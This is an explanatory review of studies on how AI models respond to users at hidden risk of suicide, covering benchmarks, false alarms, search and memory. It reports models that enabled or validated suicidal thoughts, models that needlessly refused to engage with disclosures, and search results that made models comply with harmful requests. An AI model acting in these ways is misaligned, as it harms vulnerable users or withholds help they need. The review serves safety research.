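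A model may not acknowledge the risk even when the user states it directly. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), one model acknowledged the risk in its first reply 85% of the time when the user mentioned past self-injury, but only 27% of the time when the user mentioned past suicidal thoughts. The odds of an acknowledgment rose by 62% about every two turns as users disclosed more. One such rise would take a 27% chance to about 37%. A user who asks a dangerous question early in the conversation would benefit less from this increase.

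Companies report progress on longer conversations. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of its scenarios about suicide and self-harm, compared with 56% for Opus 4.1. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that new training improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm. These scenarios included ordinary requests whose meaning changed because of something the user had said earlier. But OpenAI doesn't give the rates before or after the change, so a 50% improvement could mean going from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

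### From recognising a crisis to offering help

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes recognising a crisis from acting on it. The test gave 25 models 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, in which clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages. As in HealthBench, each conversation has its own list of weighted criteria for a good reply, and the score is the share of the total weight that the reply earns.

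The median model scored 71.4% and the best 88.4%. Models rarely wrote anything harmful, but the median model met only 46.0% of the criteria for calming the situation. Scores were lower for conversations with several user messages (68.5%) than for single messages (74.2%), though the longer conversations may have been harder.

In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, its final reply left out at least one step towards help that the clinicians had listed. The researchers examined 200 of these conversations. The model still named a crisis line or emergency service in 77.0% of them, and offered no route to human help in 5.5%. In about a fifth of those with several messages, the model had mentioned a source of help earlier but left it out of the final reply.

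A model can identify the danger and still enable it. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) describes a case where Qwen3-30B-A3B noted that a simulated user intended to die, rated her distress as moderate, and gave a reply that the researchers classed as enabling. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) compared four deployed assistants in a scenario about a teenage girl with suicidal thoughts. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 recognised the risk in their first replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro later called her wish to escape a "desire for peace" and suggested distractions without referring her to anyone. Grok 4.3 gave crisis lines but also validated the suicidal thoughts. These are single conversations, so they illustrate kinds of failure but can't establish which assistant is safest.

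Chatbots that direct users to help may also get the details wrong. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* describes a study of 29 chatbots in which most offered emergency resources but often could not give accurate information about them.

### What search might change

None of these studies reports how the same assistant handles hidden-risk questions with search on and with search off, so nobody has yet measured how search affects this problem. Common Sense Media (2026), a US non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested Claude with live web search on and off. It found that Claude offered crisis resources when testers signalled a crisis, even if they then tried to change the subject, but it did not report this finding separately for each setting.

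Search may make models' answers to these questions less safe. Nawal and colleagues found that relevant pages made several models more likely to comply with harmful requests. A hidden-risk question should retrieve especially relevant pages, because its wording is ordinary and many reliable pages answer it. Filtering those pages for dangerous content would help little, since they are harmless to most readers. Instructing the model to answer only from the retrieved documents could also discourage it from responding to something the user said earlier in the conversation.

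Search could also help if the assistant recognises the risk, since it could run a second query for a local crisis line and avoid giving an outdated number. These are predictions from related experiments. A fairly simple way to test them would be to give a model the same conversations with and without search results for the final question.

### False alarms

People who want assistants to respond well to users in danger disagree about how readily an assistant should infer danger and what it should do next.

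Programs that detect a crisis differ in how often they flag one. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), three judge models examined the same 3,000 items. Claude flagged 16.2% as showing a crisis, Gemini 12.0% and GPT-5 10.7%. All three gave the same verdict on about 93% of the items. Judged against a psychologist's assessments, they raised false alarms more often than they missed a crisis. A smaller judge model built from this work caught 92% of crises.

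Missing fewer crises usually means accepting more false alarms, and most alarms can be false even when a detector is good, because crises are rare. In the made-up example, the alarm is wrong for 20 out of every 21 people who mentioned despair. Whether acting on it is worthwhile depends on the action. If p is the chance that the user is at risk, acting makes sense when

p × benefit to a user at risk > (1 − p) × cost to a user who is not

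With p at 4.8%, the benefit has to be about 20 times the burden. A kind sentence and a helpline number easily pass this test, because they annoy most users only briefly. Withholding dangerous information probably passes too, if the user can do without it. Refusing to explain automatic bill payments does not pass, because it protects nobody.

Stronger measures need better evidence. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, another review, cites a study in which GPT-4o recommended hospitalisation for every veteran described to it, however low the immediate risk. The review found that chatbots did adequately when risk was very high or very low but failed in intermediate cases. Questions whose wording does not show the user's risk will often be among those intermediate cases.

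Developers can limit unnecessary refusals, at least in their own tests. Anthropic reports that its recent models refused no more than 0.075% of harmless requests in its single-message tests on suicide and self-harm. These tests don't measure how often the models would misread an innocent question that follows a sad remark.

### When refusal is the harm

A refusal can also hurt the person it is meant to protect. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, gave eight models social media posts in which people disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Phi-4-mini declined to engage with 20.9% to 28.4% of the posts, depending on the dataset, and Llama-3.1-8B with 9.5% to 18.9%. Most of the other models rarely declined. Most of the posts did not ask for dangerous information, so there was usually little reason to refuse.

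The researchers then tried two remedies, separately and together. Labelling the post as a disclosure of suicidal thoughts or self-harm made models engage more but did not reliably make their replies safer. Giving models a response protocol written with clinicians reduced both refusals and risky replies. So an assistant that correctly infers distress may still respond badly without instructions on what to do.

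Filters can fail in the same way. Rein and colleagues found that one model's service returned nothing for 34.2% of conversations in which the user was becoming agitated, but for only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. A test that counted refusals as safe would have scored these empty responses as safe.

When an assistant is unsure whether a user is at risk, asking is often better than guessing. Before answering any question whose answer could be dangerous, it can mention the user's earlier remark and ask directly whether they are thinking about suicide. The protocol that Goel and colleagues tested includes such direct safety checks. The check takes only a few seconds and gives a user who is at risk a chance to say so.

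### Remembering distress

Signs of risk may also appear in an earlier conversation. OpenAI now has a model write "safety summaries", short notes on earlier signs of serious risk, which ChatGPT can use in later chats. In OpenAI's tests with GPT-5.5 Instant, its work on risk across conversations improved safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases by 39%. OpenAI again did not give the starting rate. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without the notes.

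The drawback is that OpenAI keeps a record of some users' worst moments, and the record may be wrong. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contained errors. A mistaken summary could make ChatGPT treat a novelist or a worried parent as a suicide risk in a later conversation. OpenAI limits the summaries to serious safety concerns and keeps them only for a limited time, but it does not say how long or give a false-alarm rate.

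Search providers don't need this information. The assistant can check the whole conversation for signs of risk, decide how to reply, and still send a query about bill payments that reveals nothing about the user.
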